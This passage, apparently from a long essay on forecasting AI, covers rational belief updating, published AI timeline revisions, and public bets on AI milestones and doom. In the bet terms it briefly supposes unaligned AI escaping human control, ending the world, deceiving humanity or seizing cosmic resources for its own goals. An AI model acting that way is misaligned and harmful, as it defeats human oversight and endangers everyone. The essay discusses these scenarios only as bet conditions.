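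The rule applies to the average change, so the most likely change can still be predictable. A commenter on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update* gives the example of rolling a ten-sided die once a day for ten days. The chance of at least one zero starts at about 65%, then falls to 61%, 57% and so on until a zero appears. A decline is 90% likely on the first day, but the 10% chance of a jump to 100% balances it. In the same way, someone who expects a small risk of doom every year until 2050 will lower their p(doom) after almost every safe year. Carlsmith describes the opposite case, in which the danger depends on AGI and AGI is probably coming. Worry then rises gradually as AGI gets nearer, and would drop sharply if progress stalled. So although Yudkowsky mocked Metaculus users for repeatedly moving their dates in a predictable direction, those moves alone didn't prove a mistake.

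### A test that needs no outcome

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019), the economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin use the martingale property to test whether people change their minds too much. They define movement as the sum of the squared changes in a credence, and uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the credence. Uncertainty is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For anyone who follows Bayes' rule, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty. People whose credences move a lot without getting closer to 0% or 100% are therefore probably overreacting.

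The proof takes one line of algebra. When a credence goes from p to q, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q).

The forecaster already knows p, and p − q averages zero, so the expression averages zero. Carol's expected movement is 0.27 × 0.2² + 0.73 × 0.074², or about 0.015, and her uncertainty falls from 0.09 to an average of 0.075.

Dave's p(doom) goes from 10% to 30%, back to 10%, and then to 30% again. Each change adds 0.04, so his total movement is 0.12. His uncertainty rises from 0.09 to 0.21, which is a reduction of −0.12. His movement therefore exceeds his uncertainty reduction by 0.24, whereas for a Bayesian this difference is zero on average.

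Dave may have been unlucky with the evidence, although his revisions look bad. A Bayesian at 10% has at most a one in three chance of ever reaching 30%. From there, the chance of falling back to 10% is at most 7/9, because the credence in survival would have to rise from 70% to 90%. The chance of then climbing to 30% again is at most one in three. The product is 7/81, so up to about 9% of perfect Bayesians who start at 10% could make Dave's moves. Augenblick and Rabin prove that total movement, the sum of the squared changes, exceeds 1.64 at most 5% of the time from a starting point of 10%. Dave would need about 41 swings of 20 points to reach 1.64.

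Luck averages out over many series. Augenblick and Rabin recommend their main test only when total movement is at least 3, which 25 series like Dave's would provide. They applied it to 3,408 people's forecasts of 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than the fall in uncertainty justified. Careless reporting would have to be implausibly bad to explain the gap. People who moved too much in the first half of a year also tended to do so in the second. In betting prices on sports matches, movement was within 5% of the fall in uncertainty.

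*Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, using an experiment and data from betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Overreaction may be a particular danger with AI, where small pieces of news arrive constantly.

The test is much worse at detecting stubbornness. Someone who says 99% and never changes the number has no movement and no fall in uncertainty, so the two match. That is a serious gap, given that months of argument in the 2022 tournament changed few minds. The test also can't detect a bad starting point, because a person can update correctly from an absurd credence.

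### Trying it on p(doom)

The equality holds over any stretch of a series of forecasts, even if the question never resolves, so critics could apply the test to p(doom) today. Nobody appears to have published such a test of p(doom) or of AI timelines. *Martingale Score* (2025) applies a related test to forecasts that language models make on Metaculus and Polymarket questions, not to forecasts about AI.

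The closest attempt is a LessWrong post by Thomas Kwa, *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently*. Kwa imagines a p(doom) that starts at 50% and moves one percentage point at a time until it reaches 0% or 100%. The starting uncertainty is 0.25 and each step adds 0.0001 of movement, so the expected number of steps is 2,500. If the evidence arrives evenly over ten years, that means four or five changes a week. One reader, whose figure often moved by five points within one to three weeks, did the same calculation for five-point steps, got about ten a year, and concluded, "I'm currently updating 'too much'".

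Another commenter, Lawrence, objected that the number of steps depends on how evidence arrives. If doom would come without warning at some point in the ten years, the credence would change by less than a tenth of a percentage point in a typical week, until one enormous jump. In both patterns, the expected squared changes add up to 0.25, as Augenblick and Rabin's equality requires. Kwa and Lawrence agreed that people shouldn't aim for a set number of updates, and noted that some of the movement in people's figures comes from mood.

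A formal test would be difficult because few people publish a p(doom) often enough to form a series, and all the series would concern the same event and respond to the same news. A hundred people's figures would therefore provide far less evidence than a hundred independent series. It would be easier to test how the same people revise their forecasts on many different AI questions, and the platforms have the data for this. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update* reports a simpler check on about 1,000 yes-or-no questions on all topics. Forecasts that rose one day tended to fall the next, which the writer attributes to noise. Forecasts on the most popular questions tended slightly, if anything, to keep moving in the same direction.

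### How AI timelines have moved

Many more people publish dates for AGI than publish a series of p(doom) figures, but dates are harder to test. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a series of expected values, such as average arrival years, can't reveal overreaction unless the forecaster also says how uncertain each one is. Median dates can also drift when the forecaster has made no mistake. Someone who gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in each year has a median about six and a half years away, and after every year without AGI the median date becomes a year later.

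Foster and Stine (2021), in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, get round this by picking a fixed threshold, such as the end of 2030, and tracking the forecast probability of an outcome below it. For a good forecaster, that probability is a martingale like any other credence. This method would require forecasters to publish whole distributions, as the *AI 2027* team now does.

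The team has also published an unusually long history of its revisions. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland's median forecasts for when AI will at least match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The table shows some of them.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
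| 2018 | about 2070 | unknown |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | unknown |
| November 2020 | 2030 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

The early entries are less reliable than they look. Kokotajlo's first two medians are reconstructions from his forecasts on Metaculus, where he gave human-level AI by 2040 a 30% chance and later a 40% chance. His November 2020 figure was for a "point of no return", which is a different event from AGI. Lifland explains most of his changes, but he writes of his mid-2024 move from 2038 to 2035, "I forget why I updated".

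Both men then reversed direction. In April 2026, AI Futures Project moved their AGI medians about a year and a half earlier, citing faster progress on METR's time horizons and the quality of a new Claude model. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again in August. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, then gave a 50% chance that AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff would exist before 2029. By 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues all expected it in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026). They cited METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI's contribution.

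These revisions are visible, but newspapers still misread them. AI Futures Project complains that *The Guardian* and others reported a long delay by comparing the team's old most likely year, 2027, with a new median. The most likely year and the median can be years apart in the same forecast, so part of the reported delay came from comparing two different measures.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) also reports a smaller change than its title suggests. In its survey that spring, the median expert expected AGI by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047, assuming it arrives this century, but the institute gives no earlier dates for comparison. The question it repeated after nine months was about AI's impact on society by 2040, on a ten-level scale where 7 is comparable to credit cards and 8 to electricity. Among people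 who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Some individual answers moved further, with 15% of participants going up by more than a level and 11% going down by more than a level. Each participant had spread probabilities over the levels, so the institute could run a version of Augenblick and Rabin's test on the individual answers.

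Astral Codex Ten's *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) reported that the Metaculus crowd expected the "first AGI" in 2036. That question required a single system to pass the Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam and a language test, and play a video game. Meeting those requirements is easier than matching people at everything. The Metaculus date that Yudkowsky and his critics argued about has moved in both directions, but Metaculus has several AGI questions with different definitions, so that date and the 2036 one may come from different questions. The median can also move without anyone changing their mind, because users join and leave.

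### Revising to escape blame

Someone who revises a forecast often enough can always point to a version that turned out right. Kokotajlo can cite his April 2025 median if AGI arrives in 2028, or his January 2026 median if it arrives in late 2030. The usual reply is that a dated log also preserves the forecasts that missed, so a scorer can average over all the forecasts.

Suppose a forecaster says 10% for eleven months and 90% in the twelfth, and the event happens at the end of the year. The last forecast alone has an excellent Brier score of 0.01, but the average over the year is 0.74. Someone who said 90% throughout would score 0.01. Averaging still gives the forecaster no reason to keep the old number, because the penalty for the first eleven months is already fixed and the best option in the twelfth is to state their current credence. Carlsmith similarly advises anyone whose old figure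 now looks wrong to "just say 'oops'".

This answer works well for a platform with fixed questions, but less well for a blog whose writers can change the question. In August 2026, AI Futures Project estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, up from about 65% in February. It had also dropped some of the older predictions from the calculation, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing. The team also announced that its timelines would now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. That is a reasonable way to separate technology from politics, but if governments slow AI down and the dates pass, nobody will be able to count the forecasts as wrong. The team disclosed both changes. A bettor has less freedom, because someone who concedes a bet early still has to pay.

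For p(doom), averaging does not help until there is an outcome to score. Until then, a forecaster could move from 5% to 40% and back without penalty, and the log would show only the changes and any reasons the forecaster recorded.

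## Bets on AI that can be settled

In August 2026 Samuel Albanie, Tom Cohen and the philosopher William MacAskill, who helped found effective altruism, bet $60,000 that the US economy would soon grow explosively. The economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho put up $240,000 against them. Under the terms recorded in *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), the fast-growth side wins if US output per person, adjusted for inflation, rises by at least 15% within a year at any point up to the end of 2033.

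Premise 3, that people can bet on their credences and lose money when they are wrong, is clearly true of these five. It is less clear how much we can learn about their beliefs from the bet.

### From odds to credences

A fast-growth bettor stands to win $4 for every $1 at risk. If p is that bettor's credence in the boom, the expected gain per dollar is

4p − (1 − p) = 5p − 1,

which is positive only if p is above 20%. That figure is the break-even probability, the credence at which a bettor is indifferent between taking and refusing the bet. For anyone who risks a to win b, it is a/(a + b). Moll and Ho are on the other end of the same sum, so they expect to gain only if their credence in the boom is below 20%.

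The bet therefore shows whether each person is above or below 20%, but not by how much. MacAskill could be at 21% or 90%. Moll is probably far below 20%. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth* (Moll and Imas, 2026), which he wrote with fellow economist Alex Imas, calls even 10% growth "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years. Further offers could narrow the range. Someone who accepts odds of 4 to 1 but refuses 3 to 1 has a credence between 20% and 25%.

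These calculations assume that a dollar is worth the same whatever happens. In a boom that made everyone much richer, a dollar might be worth half as much to the winner. The $4 prize would then be worth $2, and the break-even probability would rise from 1/5 to 1/3. It would rise for the sceptics too, because losing would hurt them less, so Moll could rationally have made this bet with a credence of 30%.

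### What an opponent adds

A forecaster can pad a prediction log with near-certainties, as Zvi Mowshowitz complained, but a bettor has to find a claim that somebody else thinks is wrong, because nobody will bet against a near-certainty at even odds.

The opponent also has a reason to look for loopholes before agreeing. Moll proposed the growth bet on 14 August. By 16 August the two sides had agreed to measure growth from the economy's previous peak, so that a rebound from a recession wouldn't count. They had also agreed to count only humans in the population, in case official statistics ever include AI systems. If the government's figure for a quarter falls between 14.5% and 15.5%, they will wait for its third estimate.

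Losing costs money and is public. In this case nobody has handed over any money yet, so the bettors' funds aren't tied up for years, as traders' funds are on Manifold. But the winners will have to rely on the losers' honour to get paid, since the agreement is, in its own words, a commitment "backed by reputation".

A settled bet shows only who won, so in that respect it gives less information than a Brier score, which is calculated from the exact probability someone stated.

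### The Mathematical Olympiad bet

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky staked credibility instead of money. In November 2021 they argued about whether AI would transform the world gradually, as Christiano tends to expect, or very suddenly, as Yudkowsky does. They struggled to find an event they disagreed about that would resolve in time. Yudkowsky suggested several events that he thought fitted Christiano's view better than his own, such as the world economy doubling in four years before the world ended. Christiano was happy to bet on fast growth, but found it hard to write terms under which Yudkowsky could win before the end of the world.

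Christiano and Yudkowsky chose the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest in which the world's best school students tackle six problems over two days. They forecast whether an AI built before the contest could win a gold medal in any year from 2022 to 2025. Christiano first thought this was out of reach, but raised his estimate to 8% after looking up past problems and medal thresholds. He put the chance of an AI solving the hardest problem at 4%. Yudkowsky put the chance of a gold medal at 16% or higher.

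In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) stated in advance how a gold medal would change his other beliefs. His credence in transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his credence in a sudden takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. A bronze or silver medal would change neither. Because of this statement, Yudkowsky couldn't claim partial credit when Google's systems reached silver standard in 2024.

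The statement also implies that Christiano must lower his credence if the event doesn't happen. A forecaster's current credence has to equal their expected future credence, so if an event with an 8% chance would raise Christiano's credence from 25% to 40%, he must lower it to about 23.7% if the event doesn't happen.

Christiano wrote that Yudkowsky would earn one "bit" of credit for a gold medal, and that he himself would earn about an eighth of a bit if there was none. A person earns one bit by giving the actual outcome twice the probability that the other person gave it. In general, the number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the first person's probability to the second's.

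| Outcome | Christiano's probability | Yudkowsky's probability | Ratio | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 8% | 16% | 2 | 1 bit to Yudkowsky |
| No gold | 92% | 84% | 1.095 | 0.13 bits to Christiano |

Christiano put the chance of a gold medal at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16%. The payoff is the difference between their log scores in base 2, so Yudkowsky gains 1 bit if there is a gold medal and Christiano gains about 0.13 bits if there isn't. By Bayes' rule, an observer who trusted both men equally beforehand should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano after a gold medal. Each man could expect to gain from the bet by his own forecast. Christiano's expected gain was 0.92 × 0.13 − 0.08 × 1, or about 0.04 bits, and Yudkowsky's was 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits.

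A single bet of this kind is weak evidence about whom to trust. If each win doubled the observer's trust in Yudkowsky relative to Christiano, Yudkowsky would need seven wins to be trusted more than a hundred times as much. One reader thought a factor of two was far too high, because neither man had spent much effort on the question, and suggested 1.05. Christiano largely agreed and moved his remark about doubling Yudkowsky's weight to a footnote.

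The wording later caused trouble because Yudkowsky had at one point described his forecast as the "technical capability existing by end of 2025", whereas Christiano had required an AI built before the contest. An AI that solved the July 2025 problems the following December would satisfy Yudkowsky's version but not Christiano's. Before the 2025 contest, Christiano posted a clarification on the Manifold market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. He wrote that he would have given the looser version about 10%, and that if Yudkowsky claimed victory on those terms, "we just weren't predicting the same event". He also limited the AI to four and a half hours for each day's problems, ruled out partial credit, and barred companies from making a hundred attempts and reporting the best. But he would accept a company's own grading if it looked defensible.

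In July 2025 OpenAI and Google each announced that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Some readers were initially unsure whether the announcements met the terms, but Christiano confirmed that they did, and the market resolved in Yudkowsky's favour.

Yudkowsky won, but a bet only shows who was less wrong, and neither man had forecast the event well. Yudkowsky's 16% gives a Brier score of 0.71 and Christiano's 8% gives 0.85, where lower is better and a forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. Early in 2022, Manifold traders put the chance at 58%, until one of them bet it down to 40% and called the price "a steal".

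The result also gave little evidence about sudden takeoff. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that the five solved problems were unusually easy for the contest and no harder than problems AI could already solve, while the sixth was so hard that neither system found the right answer. With a more typical set of problems, the same systems might have missed gold or shown much more ability. Christiano had said in advance that the bet was "mostly just a brute test of a particular intuition" about mathematics problems. By the time the market resolved, one reader had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

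### Seven milestones

In April 2022 a post on LessWrong put the chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years at over 30%, and urged the leaders of effective altruism to raise the alarm. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who study trends in AI, thought this was much too high. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, offered to bet up to $1,000 that no more than one of these things would happen by a fixed date:

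- An AI scores over 80% in every subject of MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.
- A company trains one model with over 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or with computing worth $1 billion.
- An AI scores over 90% on MATH, a set of competition problems, without a calculator.
- An AI solves over 80% of the hardest coding problems in the APPS benchmark at the first attempt.
- An AI wins gold at the Olympiad.
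- A robot reliably washes dishes and puts them away at about human speed.
- Tesla's self-driving software makes less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

One reader, Tomás B., bet $500 against Barnett and Besiroglu's $500 that at least two would happen by the start of 2026. Another, Nathan Helm-Burger, risked $1,500 to win $500 on the same claim for 2030. To expect a profit, Helm-Burger had to think the claim more than 75% likely, while Barnett and Besiroglu needed only more than a 25% chance of winning. Barnett said he took the 2030 bet expecting to lose it.

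A reader pointed out that, at these odds, the offer didn't contradict the post that had provoked it. Someone with a 30% credence in imminent danger could sensibly refuse a bet that required over 70% confidence in something else. Barnett replied that the milestones fell well short of AGI, so anyone who expected AGI soon should give them a much higher chance than 30%. His reply holds for the exams but not obviously for the robot, because, as another reader noted, an AGI might take over every country on earth and still be unable to wash dishes.

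A few months later, a new model did unexpectedly well on MATH. Barnett downloaded the problems, found that many were routine exercises, and lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to 50% for 2026 and 25% for 2030. He conceded on 16 March 2023 and Besiroglu conceded on 23 December, and both paid years before the deadlines.

When Barnett reviewed his own reasoning, the dishwashing robot was the only item he still thought they had judged correctly. The computing used to train the largest models had been doubling every six months, so the second milestone would be met by 2026 if the trend continued. The coding benchmark accepted some wrong programs. He had set the standard for Tesla without noticing that most people drive well over 100,000 miles in a lifetime.

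Barnett didn't conclude that the alarm had been justified. His median date for AI that radically changes the human condition moved from about 2070 to 2047, but he saw a "huge gap" between passing benchmarks and reshaping the economy. A reader argued that he should now believe the short timeline, since the bet was meant to test it. That goes too far, because he lost partly by choosing easy benchmarks. But the loss did expose his errors, which he found by checking claims he had previously taken from other people.

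One would-be taker wanted the bet to be void if the leading companies deliberately slowed down. When someone asked whether OpenAI had done so by spending months testing GPT-4 before releasing it, the would-be taker wasn't sure. AI Futures Project forecasts on the assumption that nobody slows AI down, so a bet on its dates would raise the same question.

### Caplan's exams

By January 2023 Barnett was betting on the other side. ChatGPT had just got a D on a labour economics exam that Bryan Caplan set for his students, and Caplan took this as a sign of "mass hysteria" about AI. He thought at least 95% of new technologies deliver far less than promised. Caplan's *AI Bet!* gives the terms of his bet with Barnett. By 30 January 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterm exams to an AI of Barnett's choice and mark the answers as if a student had written them. Barnett wins if the AI gets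 an A or A− on at least five. They bet $500 at even odds, and Barnett paid in advance. If Barnett thinks the marking is unfair, he can appeal to the economist Alex Tabarrok.

Two months later, GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the exam that ChatGPT had nearly failed, according to Caplan's *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*. Only three students had scored higher, and an A required 60. Caplan had expected a C that year and a mixture of As and Bs by 2029. "Base rates have clearly failed me," he wrote. To make sure the answers weren't in GPT-4's training data, he gave it an exam from a new course. *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* (Caplan) reports that GPT-4 scored higher than every student.

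Caplan didn't concede, because inflation was reducing what he would have to repay and he still gave himself a 10% to 15% chance of winning by luck. The bet runs until 2029, and neither man appears to have announced a settlement. In early 2025 Manifold traders gave Caplan a 7% chance of winning, according to a related-questions list on the market *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*.

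By the spring of 2023, Barnett expected to lose his bet on the seven milestones and Caplan expected to lose his bet on the exams, but only Barnett conceded. A bettor who cares about money has no reason to concede early, so he may keep a bet open after he stops expecting to win. Observers could tell that Caplan had changed his mind only because he also stated a probability.

### When one side is the judge

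Caplan later made a longer bet with Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky expects AI to change the world economy drastically, but doesn't know whether for better or worse. *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* sets out the terms. Karnofsky wins $5,000 if, in any year up to 2044, world output is at least four times its 2024 level or at most half of it. Otherwise Caplan wins $1,000. Karnofsky's break-even probability is therefore about 17%. Quadrupling in 20 years takes average growth of about 7% a year.

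Caplan alone decides who has won, and he must pay if he finds it "plausible" that output crossed either line "conceptually, as opposed to officially". Karnofsky wanted this rule because official statistics might miss the strangest outcomes. If AI systems were building enormous quantities of things in space for their own purposes, national accounts might not include them, but Caplan has promised to count them. Moll's bet relies on a published government series, so production of that kind would not count.

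Outsiders have to trust Caplan to rule fairly, although he has $5,000 and a reputation for winning at stake. The low standard of "plausible" partly offsets this conflict of interest, as does the bet's publicity, because readers could compare his ruling with the terms. Letting a friendly opponent decide also allowed Karnofsky to bet on something close to his actual belief, without reducing it to benchmark scores.

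Karnofsky's bet covers some catastrophes as well as booms, because he would also win if a disaster halved world output. But the stakes would be void if the disaster killed either man.

### Whether bets reveal beliefs

People who dislike risk may refuse a bet even when they expect to gain from it, depending on how much they can afford to lose. A standard way to model dislike of risk is to assume that a person values each doubling of their wealth equally. Under that assumption, someone with $1 million needs a credence of 20.4% to accept MacAskill's bet of $10,000 against $40,000, barely above the 20% needed to break even on average. Someone with $50,000 needs 27.5%.

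A refusal is therefore poor evidence of insincerity, which is a problem for Caplan's proposal that people who refuse large bets should become laughingstocks. An accepted bet is better evidence of sincerity, because a cautious person who accepts must have a credence even higher than the odds require.

Publicity has the opposite effect, because it gives people a reason to accept bets they expect to lose. A commenter on Caplan (2016) asked why one of his opponents had accepted much worse odds than an anonymous market offered, and compared the extra value of a public bet to the entertainment people pay for at a casino. Helm-Burger said he bet against Barnett "to convince people that I take my beliefs seriously". If that was worth $200 to him, win or lose, his break-even probability was 65% instead of 75%.

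Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage have bet, at lopsided odds, on how many of ten tasks AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. The tasks range from following the plot of a new film to writing "Pulitzer-caliber" books, and a panel of judges will decide the result. If AI can do eight or more, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Brundage had to be about 91% confident of winning to expect to break even. In January 2025, forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, according to Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*.

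But Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027*, also promise to donate the same sums whoever wins, so the only financial stake is who picks the charity. Losing that choice is a much smaller loss than $20,000, so Brundage could accept the bet with a credence well below 91%. A note in the announcement warns readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds. The odds show only that his credence is below 91%, which is true of nearly every sceptic.

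### Who bets, and on what

Caplan's record shows why it matters which bets a person chooses to take. He once reported that he had won all 20 of his bets that had come due, and argued on Econlib that one win may be luck but a long unbroken run almost certainly shows superior judgment. He had won 24 by the time he bet on his exams, according to Barnett's *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. Commenters suspected him of betting only on easy questions. A well-calibrated bettor who bets only when 95% sure will win 20 out of 20 more than a third of the time, compared with about once in 90 attempts when 80% sure.

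One commenter on Econlib (2017) suggested adding up the money won instead of counting wins, which would take the odds into account. Yudkowsky replied to the doubters there that Caplan wins a lot of bets and "It means something important." Yudkowsky has a point, because each easy win still required an opponent who had publicly taken the other side, so Caplan was at least good at spotting other people's mistakes. That skill didn't carry over to AI, where he was quickly and badly surprised.

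Some of Caplan's wins were close. In 2008 he bet that no large country would leave the European Union before 2020. Britain voted to leave in 2016 but did not leave until the end of January 2020, and a reader of his blog wondered whether he had won only because the process was slow. The person who accepts a bet can also be at a disadvantage when the other side chooses which forecast to bet on. Christiano thought he had done badly on the Olympiad bet partly because Yudkowsky had picked the one of Christiano's forecasts that Yudkowsky disagreed with most.

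The terms of a bet can matter more than the bettor's general view. In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer offered to bet Scott Alexander $5,000 that the US economy would stay basically normal for three years. DeBoer would win only if every condition on a long list held, such as unemployment staying at or below 18%. According to *People are now making wagers on when the Singularity will kick off*, Alexander replied that he expected AGI in the early 2030s, with economic effects some years later, and would take the same bet for 2036. He refused the original date, which was consistent with what he had said before.

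In *AI and the Economy*, the economist Arnold Kling thought it might be rash of deBoer to bet that no occupational category would lose half its jobs. Some categories are so small that one could collapse with little effect on the economy as a whole. Leaving that condition aside, he gave deBoer about a 60% chance of winning. But Kling expected many of the conditions to fail within six or eight years, so he thought deBoer could win the bet and still be wrong about AI. DeBoer replied that it was hard to choose thresholds that a disaster unrelated to AI wouldn't cross, since the pandemic had pushed unemployment to about 15%. One reader of deBoer's blog complained that such bets turn into "endless lawyering over definitions". Another valued them because they make people write down what they are predicting.

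Only the growth bet involves sums that would matter to most people. Barnett and Caplan could each easily absorb a $500 loss. Defenders of betting usually reply that losing also damages a bettor's reputation. Barnett seems to have felt this, as he worried that his credibility would "blow up" over a bet he had never been confident of winning. But reputation has drawbacks as a stake. After losing a bet to Caplan about unemployment, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that betting makes the ending about "the relative status of the people in question", according to a comment quoted under another post by Caplan (2016). Someone who fears humiliation may also refuse to bet, or argue about the wording instead of conceding.

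Sceptics of rapid change bet on AI too, as do people who worry about it. The academic economists Moll and Caplan and the cognitive scientist Marcus have all bet against rapid change, and sceptics have made some of the largest offers. In 2022 the technology writer Vivek Wadhwa joined Marcus in offering Elon Musk a $500,000 bet about the future of AI (Wadhwa and Marcus, 2022, *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong*). When Musk later predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Marcus challenged him again, and an investor offered to raise the stakes to $10 million (Marcus, *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI*). Musk took up neither offer.

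Few people took Barnett and Besiroglu's offer, although many LessWrong users said that they expected AGI soon. One reader wondered whether this revealed a difference between "actual beliefs vs talked about beliefs". Barnett said few accepted because hardly anyone had noticed how easy the benchmarks were.

The timing of the payment also put believers off. One reader calculated that a believer who set aside the stake for the 2030 bet would earn at most a 33% return over nearly eight years, less than they might expect from an index fund. And if AI had killed everyone or made money pointless by then, the winner would have no use for the prize. Several readers therefore suggested that the sceptic should pay first and be repaid with a gain if the world survived, an arrangement Caplan and Yudkowsky had already agreed to.

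## The end-of-the-world bet between Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky

In January 2017 Caplan sent Yudkowsky $100 by PayPal. Yudkowsky must pay him back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless non-aligned AI (AI that pursues goals nobody meant it to have) ends the world before 1 January 2030. Because the bet is prepaid, Yudkowsky can spend the money before any such catastrophe.

### What counts as the end of the world

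Yudkowsky wrote the detailed terms, which Caplan published in *My End-of-the-World Bet with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Caplan wins if biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". That test is much easier to apply than the word "doom", but it leaves out most catastrophes. Caplan would still win if AI killed seven billion people, and one reader of his blog noted that even a nuclear war started by AI wouldn't be enough for Yudkowsky to win. Caplan would lose, however, if the only survivors were a few people hiding in mine shafts.

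Yudkowsky wins if nobody is left on the Earth's surface and an AI outside human control is putting most of the resources humanity could have reached in space to uses of little value to people. He wrote that the loss of those resources is what he actually cares about. If it is unclear whether the world has ended, a third party both men accept will decide, based mainly on what has happened to the resources.

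Under another clause, Caplan wins if a particular person who controls the AI sets out to end the world in a specific way and succeeds, but not if somebody builds an AGI and turns it loose because they think it's a great idea. This distinction matters to Yudkowsky because he predicts that people will lose control of AI. Caplan would have accepted the same odds on the world ending from any cause, since he couldn't collect his winnings if it ended.

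Under the terms, the world counts as surviving if people still seem to be walking around and nobody knows of anything like an AGI, even if everyone is living in a simulation or an AI is deceiving them. If the official inflation index becomes useless, the two men will agree on another. The debt passes to Yudkowsky's main heir if that person inherits more than $200 from him.

Yudkowsky made the bet partly as a joke. In a comment under Caplan's original announcement, he explained that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, one that the Go champion Lee Sedol would beat Google's program AlphaGo and one that Donald Trump would lose the presidential election. He had sided with the superforecasters both times. Caplan kept winning his bets, so Yudkowsky decided to exploit Caplan's "amazing bet-winning ability" by getting him to bet on the survival of the world. The terms required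 Caplan to announce that Yudkowsky strongly preferred to lose.

Yudkowsky added that the bet did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance", but he thought readers might learn something from the date. When he imagined how far Caplan's luck could help, his intuition was that survival until 2030 was the most he could reasonably ask for.

### The interest rate inside the bet

If Caplan wins, his money doubles in real terms over 13 years, a return of roughly 5.5% a year above inflation. He could earn the same without betting if a safe investment paid that much, so he described the agreement as "primarily a bet that annualized real interest rates stay below 5.5%". He thought rates that high were very unlikely, but still far more likely than Yudkowsky's doomsday.

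Because of the interest, a repayment of $200 for $100 doesn't mean that Yudkowsky needs a credence of 50% to gain. Let p be the credence that AI ends the world in time, and let r be the real interest rate (the rate after inflation). Suppose that $100 today is worth 100(1 + r)¹³ in 2030 dollars to each man. The expected repayment is 200(1 − p). Caplan expects to gain if the repayment is the larger amount, and Yudkowsky expects to gain if it is the smaller. They break even when

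200(1 − p) = 100(1 + r)¹³,

which gives

p = 1 − (1 + r)¹³/2.

| Real interest rate | Value of $100 after 13 years | Break-even probability of doom |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | 50% |
| 1% | $114 | 43% |
| 2% | $129 | 35% |
| 3% | $147 | 27% |
| 4% | $167 | 17% |
| 5% | $189 | 6% |
| 5.5% | $201 | about 0% |

It isn't obvious which row to use. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, in an essay on what interest rates imply about AI, report that the real rate on 30-year US government debt averaged 0.7% in 2022 and ended the year at 1.6%. At those rates the break-even probability is between 38% and 45%. Global shares have returned about 5% a year above inflation since 1900, and at that rate it would be 6%. So two people who assign very different probabilities to the end of the world could both sensibly take Yudkowsky's side, if one compares the bet with bonds and the other with shares.

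Caplan can also do badly if AI turns out well. Chow and colleagues calculate that, in a standard model, real interest rates would rise from 3% to 31% if everyone knew economic growth was about to jump from 2% to 30% a year. Three years at 31% would more than double $100. Caplan would have won the bet but would have made more by keeping his $100 and investing it when the boom came.

### Greg Colbourn's bets

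Yudkowsky's most active successor is Greg Colbourn, an investor who supports PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI. In the spring of 2024, he thought AGI was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of bringing doom. Vasco Grilo, a donor who had moved from AI safety to animal welfare, put the risk of human extinction at one in ten million a year.

Grilo (2024) announced the bet that resulted from this disagreement in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us*. Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must transfer €20,000, adjusted for US inflation, in January 2028 to Grilo or a charity of Grilo's choice. Grilo's preferred charity was The Humane League, which campaigns for farmed animals.

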